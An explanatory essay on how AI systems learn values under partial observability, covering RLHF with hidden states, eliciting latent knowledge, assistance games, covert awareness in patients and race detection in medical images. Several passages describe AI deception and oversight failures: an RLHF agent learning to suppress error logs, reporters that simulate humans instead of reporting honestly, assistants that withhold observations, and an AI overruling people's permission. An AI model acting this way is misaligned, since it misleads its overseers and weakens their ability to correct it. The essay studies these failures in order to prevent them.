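Lang and colleagues' main example is a software task. An AI agent installs a driver for a graphics card and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. It can stop after the driver, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with error messages suppressed. People see only the log. With a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the returns are:

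| Outcome | What the log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the driver | Driver installed | 1 |
| CUDA fails, errors suppressed | Driver installed | −5 |
| CUDA fails, normal logging | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA succeeds, normal logging | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA succeeds, errors suppressed | Both installed | 11 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and people who see a driver-only log think it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. They value that log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. A standard program therefore calculates the value of suppressing errors as 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 and the value of normal logging as 3.5. The agent learns to hide its errors, although the true value of suppressing them is 3 and the true value of normal logging is 3.5.

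Knowing the people's beliefs does not solve this, because both kinds of success produce the same log. From people's choices, the AI can infer only the average return of the two, weighted by how likely people think each one is. If people think them equally likely, returns of 1 for normal success and 21 for success with errors suppressed fit the choices as well as 11 for both. With returns of 1 and 21, suppressing errors is worth 8 and normal logging is worth −1.5.

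In a companion task, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging prints nothing when NumPy installs successfully, so people can't tell this silent success from stopping after Python. A verbose setting shows that the installation worked but produces a long log that people dislike. The ambiguity in this task is zero, even though two outcomes look the same. The return from stopping after Python equals the return from installing Python and then failing at NumPy, minus the return from failing at NumPy straight away, plus the return from stopping at once. People can recognise each of those three outcomes, so their choices determine the return from stopping after Python. The average return for the shared log then gives the return from silent success.

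Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learning with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing the ambiguous log | Standard learning | Learning that models beliefs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that the agent hid a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that the agent hid a failure | Normal logging | Stops after the driver | Stops after the driver |
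| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that NumPy is installed | Stops after Python | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that NumPy is installed | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Standard learning failed in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs fixed three of them. The exception is the CUDA case worked through above, where the researchers attribute the failure to the remaining ambiguity. The other CUDA case is also ambiguous, and they attribute its success to luck. The theory therefore predicts the improvement only in the two NumPy cases.

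A real program would also have to estimate B, which varies from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the inferred returns when the ambiguity is zero. If there is any ambiguity, a program that models beliefs correctly can do worse than a standard one, because some of the return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies.

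### Unidentified values and erased distinctions

The ambiguity has a different cause from an erased distinction, although the two look similar. A predictive quotient merges comfort and pain because nothing people observe depends on the difference. In Lang and colleagues' model, people already have values over the hidden states, but their comparisons don't convey those values to the program.

Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose people know how the box is wired and see which button the AI presses, and both buttons light the lamp equally well. The lamp forecasts are the same after either press, so the two histories belong to one predictive state. But people think pain is 10 percent likely after the ordinary button and certain after the shock button. They value the two results at 0 and −9, so their comparisons of the two reveal how much they dislike pain, although nothing they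 observe later will confirm that the animal felt any.

The reverse can happen in the CUDA task. If people could read the agent's command history later, their predictive quotient would distinguish the two kinds of success, but comparisons made from the log alone would still reveal only an average.

A full belief matrix is also unrealistic, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces it with beliefs about features, the aspects of an outcome that people care about. In the sealed box, the features could be light and pain, with the return a weighted sum of the two. Someone who watches only sealed boxes always thinks pain is 10 percent likely, so their feedback determines the weight on light but not the weight on pain. If they also compare animals in glass boxes, their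 beliefs about pain vary, and their feedback determines both weights. The program can then apply the weight on pain to sealed boxes.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator misses a security flaw in a piece of code. By the same reasoning, an AI could still learn how bad the flaw is if evaluators believe that other code contains flaws of that kind.

This solution works only if the program treats pain in a glass box and pain in a sealed box as one feature. If it has a separate weight for each, it can't learn anything about sealed boxes from people's reactions to glass ones. Lang and Forré show that a designer can use a model flexible enough to include people's beliefs, which they call a covering model, without knowing exactly what those beliefs are. They suggest using the features of a large pretrained network, provided a linear map can translate them into the features people use.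 More flexible models are more likely to cover people's beliefs, but they also have more weights to determine from the feedback. Lang and Forré give sufficient conditions but don't establish whether any real network meets them.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with a related error. A reward model that uses only the current observation cannot distinguish situations that have the same observation but different histories. The paper instead computes a belief about the hidden state from the whole history and fits the reward to that belief. In practice the belief comes from an estimated model of the world, so errors in that model carry over into the learned reward.

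### Asking the AI what it knows

People could also ask the AI what its probe shows. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the problem of getting a truthful answer ELK, after its title. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a highly rated one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

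Installing more cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable planner might defeat them all, and Christiano and colleagues think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them. They would rather train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using the predictor's internal calculations.

The obvious training method uses scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes:

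- The direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's model of what is happening and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

In the sealed-box example, people could train a reporter on glass boxes, where they can see the animal. A direct translator and a human simulator would both answer every training question correctly. With sealed boxes, the direct translator would report what the probe shows, while the human simulator would answer "comfortable" every time, because people think pain is only 10 percent likely. If people sometimes mistook a quiet animal for a comfortable one during training, the human simulator would fit their answers better than the direct translator.

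A designer might try to exclude the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find plausible. In the sealed box, it would report pain 10 percent of the time, whatever the animal's condition.

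*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difficulty as translating between two models. A search for any map that matches the AI's observations to the human's may find one that translates the observations correctly but fills in everything else with human guesswork. De Blanc's method had the same weakness in the sealed box.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalizes the problem. It defines a variable as latent for an agent if the variable is not an input to the agent's decision. Astronomers had inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is concerned with the variables that are latent for whoever asks the questions. A person can also have the same data as an AI and still know less,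 as when a drone streams laser measurements that its operator can't interpret.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. The two coincide for a capable enough AI with enough information, but rewarding correct answers may not make an AI honest. They prove that if evaluators make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will give the evaluators' answers instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, training may produce an AI that gives their answers, provided they would make mistakes in some other situation and the training method does not favor some equally capable agents over others.

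The paper's title overstates the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. The theorem doesn't cover methods that favour some equally capable agents over others, perhaps by inspecting their internal workings. The analysis also assumes that people and the AI use the same variables, so it leaves out the case where nothing in the AI's model corresponds to the question.

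Researchers are still looking for practical methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator it has never had. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, address the concern that training on an imperfect signal can teach a model to deceive. They use a lie detector to flag suspicious responses while people label data. The detector is in effect another sensor, aimed at the AI instead of the box. Developers need it most for lies they can't check, where they also can't measure its accuracy.

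### AI reports as human sensors

People observe the AI's reports, so a report can refine their predictive quotient. Whether it does depends on how the report's probabilities vary with the animal's condition. The beliefs below are for people who initially think pain is 10 percent likely and know how the reporter works.

| Reporter | Chance of reporting pain if in pain | Chance of reporting pain if comfortable | Belief in pain after a report of pain | Belief in pain after a report of comfort | Splits comfort from pain |
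|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Right 90 percent of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | No such report | 0.1 | No |
| Random plausible answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

An honest, accurate report gives people the same four classes as the AI. The human simulator adds no information, because anyone could compute its answers from the lamp. A reporter that is always wrong is as informative as an honest one if people know to reverse its answers. An unreliable report therefore still refines the exact quotient unless its errors make it independent of the facts. In practice, it can mislead people long before that point, because they may not know how it errs. If a reporter is honest about glass boxes but simulates people for sealed ones, people would come to trust it because of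 its answers about glass boxes, where they don't need its help.

Reports also change what the program can learn from feedback. With an honest report, people know which of the four states they are judging, so the ambiguity disappears. The reporter that is right 90 percent of the time also removes it, because people then judge two different mixtures of comfort and pain, and two averages are enough to recover two values. A less accurate reporter makes the result less precise, because the program estimates how bad pain is by dividing the difference between the two averages by the difference in belief. The difference in belief is 0.49 for this reporter and 0.007 for one that is right 51 percent of the time, so an error of 0.01 in measuring the averages shifts the estimate by 0.02 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second.

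Even a false report can help to reveal people's values. If people believe a report that the animal is in pain, they react as they would to real pain, and a program that takes their belief into account can learn their values from the reaction. The AI can then apply those values to what its probe shows. A standard program would instead learn that people like reports of comfort, and an AI trained on its reward function would have an incentive to report comfort whether or not the animal was comfortable.

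People also don't always combine reports with their own judgement as Bayes' rule requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied human judges who saw the output of an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and found it hard to give them help that improved their oversight.

### Assistants that share the human's goal

An AI that already has people's goal, and is uncertain only about its details, may still not always tell them what it sees. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a human and an AI receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the world. They define an AI as interfering with the human's observations if it takes an action that gives the human a less informative signal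 than another action with the same effects would have.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the human does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore lets the human see its errors, unlike the RLHF agent, which learned to hide its own.

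Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere. An AI with the probe has private information, so the best solution can require interference. Suppose the human picks from a list of ten CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which ones work with the other software. If the AI can't send a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Someone who knew this policy would learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. If the AI can send free and unlimited messages, it no longer needs to interfere, though Emmons and colleagues expect that people and AIs will sometimes misunderstand each other.

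More information can also hurt people who make mistakes. In another example, one of two options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A long manual states the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better. People who follow the σ choice rule with β = 1 average about 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. The manual lets them distinguish the two cases, but they choose the worse option more often when the better one is worth only 1. So even an assistant that shares people's goals might withhold distinctions that its sensors could provide.

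These results assume that both players know the rules of the game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) makes the same assumption about a game in which a human who sees part of the state decides whether to let an AI's action go ahead. For the sealed box, this means people would have to know that the AI has a probe and what it measures.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated rounds. In its model, the human knows the hidden state, which represents the human's preferences, and the assistant has to infer it from the human's actions. In the sealed box example, this covers people's knowledge of how bad pain is, but not the AI's knowledge of whether the animal is in pain.

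## Whether distinctions only an AI can detect should count

An AI with the probe can tell comfort from pain, but the probe doesn't determine how much the difference matters. A designer must decide whether the AI's model should keep the distinction and whether comfort and pain should have different utilities. The second decision is open only if the model keeps the distinction, because merging comfort and pain forces them to share one utility. Several arguments about distinctions only an AI can detect are convincing on one of these decisions and weak on the other.

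### Values about states of the world

The main argument for counting the animal's pain starts from what people already care about:

1. People value states of the world, and not only the readings from which they infer those states.
2. The people outside the box already think pain is bad, including pain they can't observe.
3. The probe shows whether the animal is in pain.
4. So the AI should give lower utility to the states its probe identifies as painful, even though people can't identify them.

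If this is right, the probe adds no new value. It only lets the AI apply an old value to more cases.

Nozick's (1974) thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* is the best-known support for the first premise. A machine stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank, giving them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe it is really happening. If only experiences mattered, a lifetime on the machine could be as good as any life. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in, and in two surveys described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 and 71 percent of respondents agreed with him.

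Some of these people may just be attached to the lives they already have. A case Nozick added in 1989 avoids this problem because nobody in it switches lives. He asks whether we would want our children to be happy because of deceptions they would never detect, with a partner who is secretly unfaithful and friends who only pretend to admire their work. He concludes that "We care about what is actually the case." For the child, the deceived life and an honest one are predictively equivalent. Parents who think the deceived life is worse care about a difference that the child's own predictive quotient erases.

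Wentworth applies the same idea to AI in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world with a hidden genocide as highly as a peaceful one, but ranks worlds low if their pictures include news coverage of mass graves. Like a standard RLHF program, the AI may then wrongly learn that people want genocides kept out of the news.

Wentworth also raises a difficulty for the argument. Someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, but no state of the world corresponds to a happy ghost. People's values refer to things in their own world models, and an AI has to work out what, if anything, those things correspond to in the world. This casts doubt on the third premise, because the probe might measure a nerve signal that usually accompanies pain but sometimes occurs without it. People would need evidence that the signal indicates what they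 mean by pain, for example from animals they can see in glass boxes.

### Patients who are aware but cannot respond

Hospitals face a real version of the sealed box. Doctors usually test whether a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious by giving a command such as "squeeze my hand". A patient who understands but can't move looks the same as one who is unaware.

Researchers can instead ask the patient to imagine an action and measure brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or EEG, which records electrical signals through the scalp. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that the fMRI test compares the patient's response to commands such as "imagine playing tennis" with the responses of healthy volunteers. The first large study suggested that about 10 percent of seemingly unresponsive patients could follow such commands.

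*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within seven days of it, an fMRI test, an EEG test or both.

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Response on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 241 | 60 (25%) |
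| Observed | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Examiners had classed only about half of the 60 patients as unconscious. The others had shown some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. By the study's percentages, about 28 of the roughly 140 patients diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, or one in five, responded to commands on a scan.

Bodien and colleagues warn that failing to detect awareness could affect decisions about withdrawing life support. They add that patients may suffer less if families and staff know they are aware and treat them accordingly. People already cared whether patients were aware before scanners revealed covert awareness, and the scans changed only their view of which patients were.

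The scans, however, found no response in 69 of the 112 patients who had followed commands at the bedside, so a negative scan is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. If the scans missed the same share of patients able to follow commands in the other group of 241, and never gave a false positive, about 65 percent of that group could follow commands. This is only a rough illustration, because the scans' miss rate may differ between the groups. The fMRI and EEG results also agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the share of covertly responsive patients ranged from 2 to 45 percent across centres. An AI that treated every negative scan as proof of unawareness could do more harm than doctors who had no scanner and knew they were unsure.

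An ordinary camera can also reveal responses that people miss. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) tested a program called SeeMe on 37 comatose patients and 16 healthy volunteers. Participants heard one of three commands ("open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile") ten times through headphones while a camera filmed their faces. The program tracked individual pores at a resolution of about 0.2 millimetres and counted a video as positive if the face responded to at least three of the ten repetitions.

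The program SeeMe detected a response to the eye command in 30 of the 36 patients with usable videos, while clinicians saw eye-opening in 25. It first detected the response an average of 9.1 days after injury, compared with 13.2 days for clinicians. Two people who watched the same videos saw responses to an average of 2.8 commands out of ten, while the program detected responses to 5.4.

A patient's face can move after a sound even if the patient understood no words, so Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the command from the movement alone. It was right 81 percent of the time for the eye command, 47 percent for the smile and 37 percent for the tongue, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. The evidence of understanding is therefore much stronger for the eye command than for the other two. Five patients responded according to SeeMe but never followed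 a command in a clinical examination during the study. Three of them regained consciousness before leaving hospital. The other two did not and may have been false positives.

Bodien and colleagues cite earlier studies that link covert awareness to faster recovery. Observers would therefore predict different outcomes for aware and unaware patients, so the distinction is not strictly erased. The closest match to the sealed box is an aware patient who dies without ever responding. Few people would think this patient's awareness mattered less than that of someone who recovered and could describe it.

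### The affected being as an observer

The animal feels its own pain, so the pain isn't a distinction that "only an AI can detect". If we count the animal as an observer, its predictive quotient separates comfort from pain, with or without a probe. Combining its sensations with people's view of the lamp would distinguish all four states. The AI's probe then passes on what the animal already senses to others who can do something about it.

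Pain affects how someone feels, which is a stronger reason to count it than the fact that an instrument can register it. An instrument could also register the direction in which a molecule points, but that direction makes no difference to how anyone feels.

A test based only on the subject's own observations is too narrow, though, to capture everything that matters. Nozick's deceived child never senses the deception, so the test would rate the deceived life as just as good as the honest one. Nozick extends the point to animals. He thinks no one can reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them until someone has worked out what matters to people besides experience and shown that it doesn't apply to animals.

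The test also assumes that we know which observers can feel. A thermostat senses temperature, so it is formally an observer, and its quotient separates warm rooms from cold ones, but that is no reason to think cold rooms are bad for it. A probe can show that something has two internal states, but we need other evidence to tell whether one of them is unpleasant. Even in the hospital studies, following a command is evidence that a patient understands language, but only indirect evidence of how the patient feels.

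### Differences nobody had conceived of

People outside the box have a concept of pain, but an AI might detect differences for which they have no concept. A critic can argue that a person's utility function covers only the states the person can represent. On this view, people have no attitude to a difference they have never conceived of, so an AI that assigns different utilities to states that differ only in that way has invented a value and attributed it to them.

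*The Pointers Problem* contains a partial reply. People can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about, because a general concern covers cases that nobody has considered individually. An AI can apply such a concern to a newly discovered case without inventing a new one. This works only if the concern is general enough to cover the new distinction, which is sometimes unclear.

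Philosophers have used jade to argue about this kind of case. The name covers two materials that look similar but differ chemically. Nephrite is rich in calcium and magnesium, and jadeite in sodium and aluminium. The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846, then found in 1863 that some intensely green stones were chemically different and named them jadeite (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012, *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*).

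The philosopher Hilary Putnam believed that Chinese speakers had always applied their word for jade to both nephrite and jadeite. Joseph LaPorte disputes this history in a book that Levy reviewed in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). On LaPorte's account, Chinese craftsmen had worked with nephrite for thousands of years and immediately recognized jadeite as a different stone. After a period of debate, people decided to call it jade anyway. Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, dates commercial imports of jadeite from Burma to after 1784. Chinese carvers were therefore probably distinguishing the stones decades before Damour's chemical analysis, which was news mainly to Europeans.

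LaPorte concludes that the composition of the stones didn't settle whether jadeite was jade, and that people could have correctly decided either way. People made opposite choices in two similar cases, extending "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones with the same structure but keeping "ruby" for red stones. *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence* (LaPorte, 2009) rejects the usual view that scientists discover the nature of a kind while the meaning of its name stays the same.

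LaPorte's account of the history may be too simple. Barnes describes *yu*, the Chinese word usually translated as jade, as a traditional term for beautiful stones worth carving that now covers many rocks and minerals. If it was already that broad when jadeite arrived, including jadeite took less of a decision than LaPorte suggests. Levy objects that people who sometimes distinguish the two stones may call both jade as casually as others call koalas bears. A review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that experts came to regard jade as two kinds without encouraging the public to use the word differently.

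LaPorte's argument is about words, but jade prices suggest that something similar can happen with values. Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) report in *Broken Bangle* that Chinese buyers often treat jadeite jade (*fei cui*) as its own category. Its most expensive colour is emerald green, while nephrite's is white. A collector who had seen only nephrite would have had no settled view of what a bright green piece of jadeite was worth. An AI that claimed to have worked out the right price from the collector's earlier purchases would have been making it up.

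The case of pain differs from the case of jade in what people value. Buyers prized jade for its colour, polish and toughness, and learning a stone's composition doesn't change these qualities. In the sealed box, people care about the hidden condition itself. One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to ask how people would judge their earlier choices once they knew more. Someone who had been pressing the shock button would probably be horrified to learn what it did. A European who learned that a treasured jade bowl was really jadeite might feel cheated or might not care, and neither reaction would be a mistake.

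Aronowitz (2024) gives a deeper reason for caution in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. She argues that the way people divide up possibilities is part of how they value things. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but still plans her meals by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because her old values survive in the options she considers. If this is right, an AI that replaces people's categories with finer ones may change their values as well as their model.

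Another of her characters, Hamza, cares about birds and wants to buy windows that won't harm them. He chooses between single and double glazing, although he knows the coating on the glass matters more. Aronowitz thinks he could reasonably resolve the conflict either by sorting windows differently or by caring less about birds. The usual view is that Hamza has the right values and should change his categories.

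The people outside the box plan with a model of a lamp because they have no sensor that can detect the animal's pain, so their model reveals nothing about whether they care about the animal. Hamza, by contrast, neglects a difference he could have used, which may reveal something about his values. Aronowitz's argument relies on the limits of human memory and computation, and she says it doesn't apply to ideal agents. Her view is more relevant once the AI has told people about the pain, because they then have to decide how to include it in their plans. The AI can't infer that decision from their old model.

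### Differences that should not affect decisions

A sensitive enough instrument could detect a difference between almost any two states of the box, down to the position of every hair on the animal. Most of these differences don't matter, and some would be wrong to act on. So an AI has no reason to assign two states different utilities just because it can tell them apart.

Race, for example, is a difference between hospital patients that it would often be wrong to act on. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one, from medical images. Radiologists widely believe that these images contain no information about race. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a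 group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnosis and body type | 0.64–0.65 |

The lower rows show tests of whether the networks were detecting something else that varies between groups, such as body size or disease. None of these factors came close to explaining the results from images. Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the X-rays. The networks still did well after a filter had removed every recognisable anatomical feature, and did better than chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole.

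Other studies have had less success inferring race from medical images. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays reached an AUC of only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, but they were much worse at predicting race and did not transfer well between hospitals. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between groups. The ability to infer race may therefore depend on the type of image, and Gichoya and colleagues could rule out only the explanations they tested.

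A model could still cause harm if every racial group were given the same utility. Suppose a disease affects 20 percent of patients in each of two equally large groups, but doctors recorded 90 percent of the cases in one group and only 70 percent in the other. A model trained on those records that can infer a patient's group will estimate the risk at 18 percent for the first group and 14 percent for the second. A model that can't tell the groups apart will estimate 16 percent for everyone. The first model repeats the doctors' bias even though it values both groups equally. Gichoya and colleagues cite research in which AI systems reading chest X-rays were more likely to wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy.

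The designer's third decision is therefore whether the AI may use a distinction when it chooses what to do. A utility function can't settle this, because an agent can use a difference it doesn't value as a clue to something it does value. Merging the groups isn't a simple solution either, because deleting the race labels leaves the information spread throughout the images and removes the labels auditors need to find the gap between 18 and 14 percent. A better policy would keep the labels for auditing, give the groups equal utility, and forbid the system from letting race affect its diagnoses.

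The objection refutes the claim that every detectable difference should count. But the argument for counting pain is based on what people already value, not on that claim.

### Who controls the sensors

If the AI's distinctions count, the owner of its sensors gains influence over what matters. The owner of the box could install a probe for the animal's market weight but none for pain, or a pain probe with a threshold so high that it registers only the worst agony. People outside couldn't check either choice by looking at the lamp. *The Pointers Problem* makes the related point that people will probably overlook a difference unless the AI already treats it as important enough to show them.

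The influence could go further if Aronowitz is right about categories. In another of her examples, Zaid doesn't care about birds but often makes plans with his brother, who does. Zaid picks up his brother's categories, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds. People who plan with an AI every day could pick up its categories too, including any that suit the company that chose its sensors. They might later sincerely endorse those categories, and it would be hard to tell whether they would have done so without the AI's influence.

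However, refusing to count what only the AI detects doesn't take power away from owners. Somebody built the box so that people see the lamp on the outside but not the animal inside. If only the distinctions people can make for themselves counted, an owner could keep any suffering from counting by hiding it from people.

People can also check an instrument that detects things they can't by testing it on cases where they already know the answer. The centres in Bodien and colleagues' study first tested their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, of whom 70 to 100 percent gave a detectable response. That result alone would have made the methods look dependable. Only tests on patients with brain injuries who could follow commands at the bedside showed how often the methods missed such people. Checks on easy cases can therefore be badly misleading, as they can for an AI reporter that is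 honest only about glass boxes.

Independent instruments give some further protection. If two probes are each right 90 percent of the time and make independent errors, both will wrongly indicate pain in a comfortable animal only 1 percent of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the probes come from the same manufacturer and share a fault. The protection also depends on people taking disagreement between instruments seriously. The near-chance agreement between fMRI and EEG may mean that the two methods measure different things, or that patients' awareness changes between tests.

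The worry about owners justifies outside testing and a choice of suppliers. It is also a good reason not to assume that pain is absent when there are no readings. But it doesn't justify ignoring a reading that has passed the tests.

### Four policies for the sealed box

To compare what an AI could do with a distinction whose value is unclear, suppose the ordinary button lights the lamp half the time and the shock button always lights it. People's stated goal covers only the lamp, which is worth 1 when lit. The AI detects with its probe that the shock button puts the animal into a state they have never discussed. If they understood this state, there is a probability p that they would regard it as pain and value it at −10. Otherwise they wouldn't mind it. Explaining the state and asking them reduces the total value by 0.05.

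The ordinary button is worth 0.5 and the shock button is worth 1 − 10p on average. If the AI asks first and then does what people want, the average is

0.5p + 1(1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.95 − 0.5p

The AI could follow any of four policies:

- Treat merged states alike. The AI carries over the people's lamp goal unchanged, so it always presses the shock button.
- Use an expected value. The AI values the new state at its average, −10p, and picks the better button.
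- Ask people after informing them. The AI always explains what it has found and follows their answer.
- Keep the distinction and leave its value uncertain. The AI keeps both possible values in mind and asks only when the answer is worth the cost.

| Policy | p = 0.04 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat merged states alike | 0.600 | −7.000 | −8.900 |
| Use an expected value | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
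| Ask people after informing them | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.455 |
| Leave the value uncertain | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.500 |

Treating merged states alike is the worst policy unless people almost certainly don't mind. An AI that uses an expected value avoids the disasters in the last two columns, but in the first column it presses the shock button without checking, because a 4 percent chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than half a lamp. Asking would have revealed when people object.

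Leaving the value uncertain does at least as well as the other policies in every column. Under this policy, the AI asks when p is between about 0.005 and 0.9, and otherwise acts without asking. The policy does better than using an expected value only because the AI can learn more. If the AI had to choose a button without asking or waiting, the two policies would always make the same choice.

The table also assumes that people answer correctly, which makes asking look safer than it is. Suppose p is 0.8, and that one time in ten people who would object misunderstand the explanation and approve the shock. The value of asking and obeying then falls to

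0.8 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−9)) + 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 = −0.21

This is worse than pressing the ordinary button without asking. An AI that stays uncertain can allow for the misunderstanding. Even after people approve, it assigns a 29 percent chance that they would object if they understood, so it should not press the shock button. In this case their answer can't change its choice, so it has no reason to ask.

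That caution is also risky, because an AI that discounts people's answers can end up overruling them. Here the AI only declines to act on a permission, which leaves people with a lamp that works half the time. But if people forbade the shock and the AI pressed the button because it thought they had misunderstood, it would be replacing their judgment with its own, and they might never find out. The calculation also assumes that the verdict of informed people is the correct value.

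Using an uncertain value also requires someone to supply probabilities. A high p is reasonable for pain, given how people react to animals they can see. But for a state unlike anything people have experienced, the AI may have no good basis for choosing between 0.04 and 0.8, even though an AI that can't ask would press different buttons at those two values.

### The cost of keeping distinctions

Designers who are unsure what people value have reason to keep more detail, since they can merge distinctions later but may be unable to recover one the model has already erased.

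Merging two states matters less if the AI can still recover the difference between them. If the animal is still in pain and the probe still works, the AI can take another reading and separate the states again. If the pain has ended and left no trace, the distinction is lost once the AI discards its record. Cheng and colleagues recorded 872 videos of their patients, which someone with a better program could analyse again. A hospital that had kept only the word "unresponsive" in each patient's notes could not do this.

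Keeping more distinctions can greatly increase the data an AI needs. Thirty independent yes-or-no distinctions produce more than a billion combinations, far too many to learn about separately. The AI can avoid much of this problem by storing thirty separate facts, just as the small transformers represented independent processes separately. That works less well when the facts interact, for instance if a painful shock matters more to an animal that is already ill.

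Aronowitz describes a way to weigh these costs. The value of a representation c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the best plan the agent can make with that representation, U is the plan's expected utility and C is the cost of using the representation. Suppose the AI will learn what people think of the animal's state before it chooses a button. If they object, keeping the distinction saves it from a result of −9 and gives it 0.5 instead, a gain of 9.5. If they don't object, keeping it gains nothing. With a cost of 0.01, the distinction is worth keeping when the chance of an objection is above about 0.1 percent. Pain passes easily, while the position of each hair on the animal almost certainly doesn't.

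The formula depends on an estimate of how likely a distinction is to matter, and that estimate is least reliable for distinctions nobody has thought about. This is a reason to keep raw records for a while, even when the working model is coarse. The AI could plan with a few states and store the probe's readings separately, so people could return to them if their views changed.

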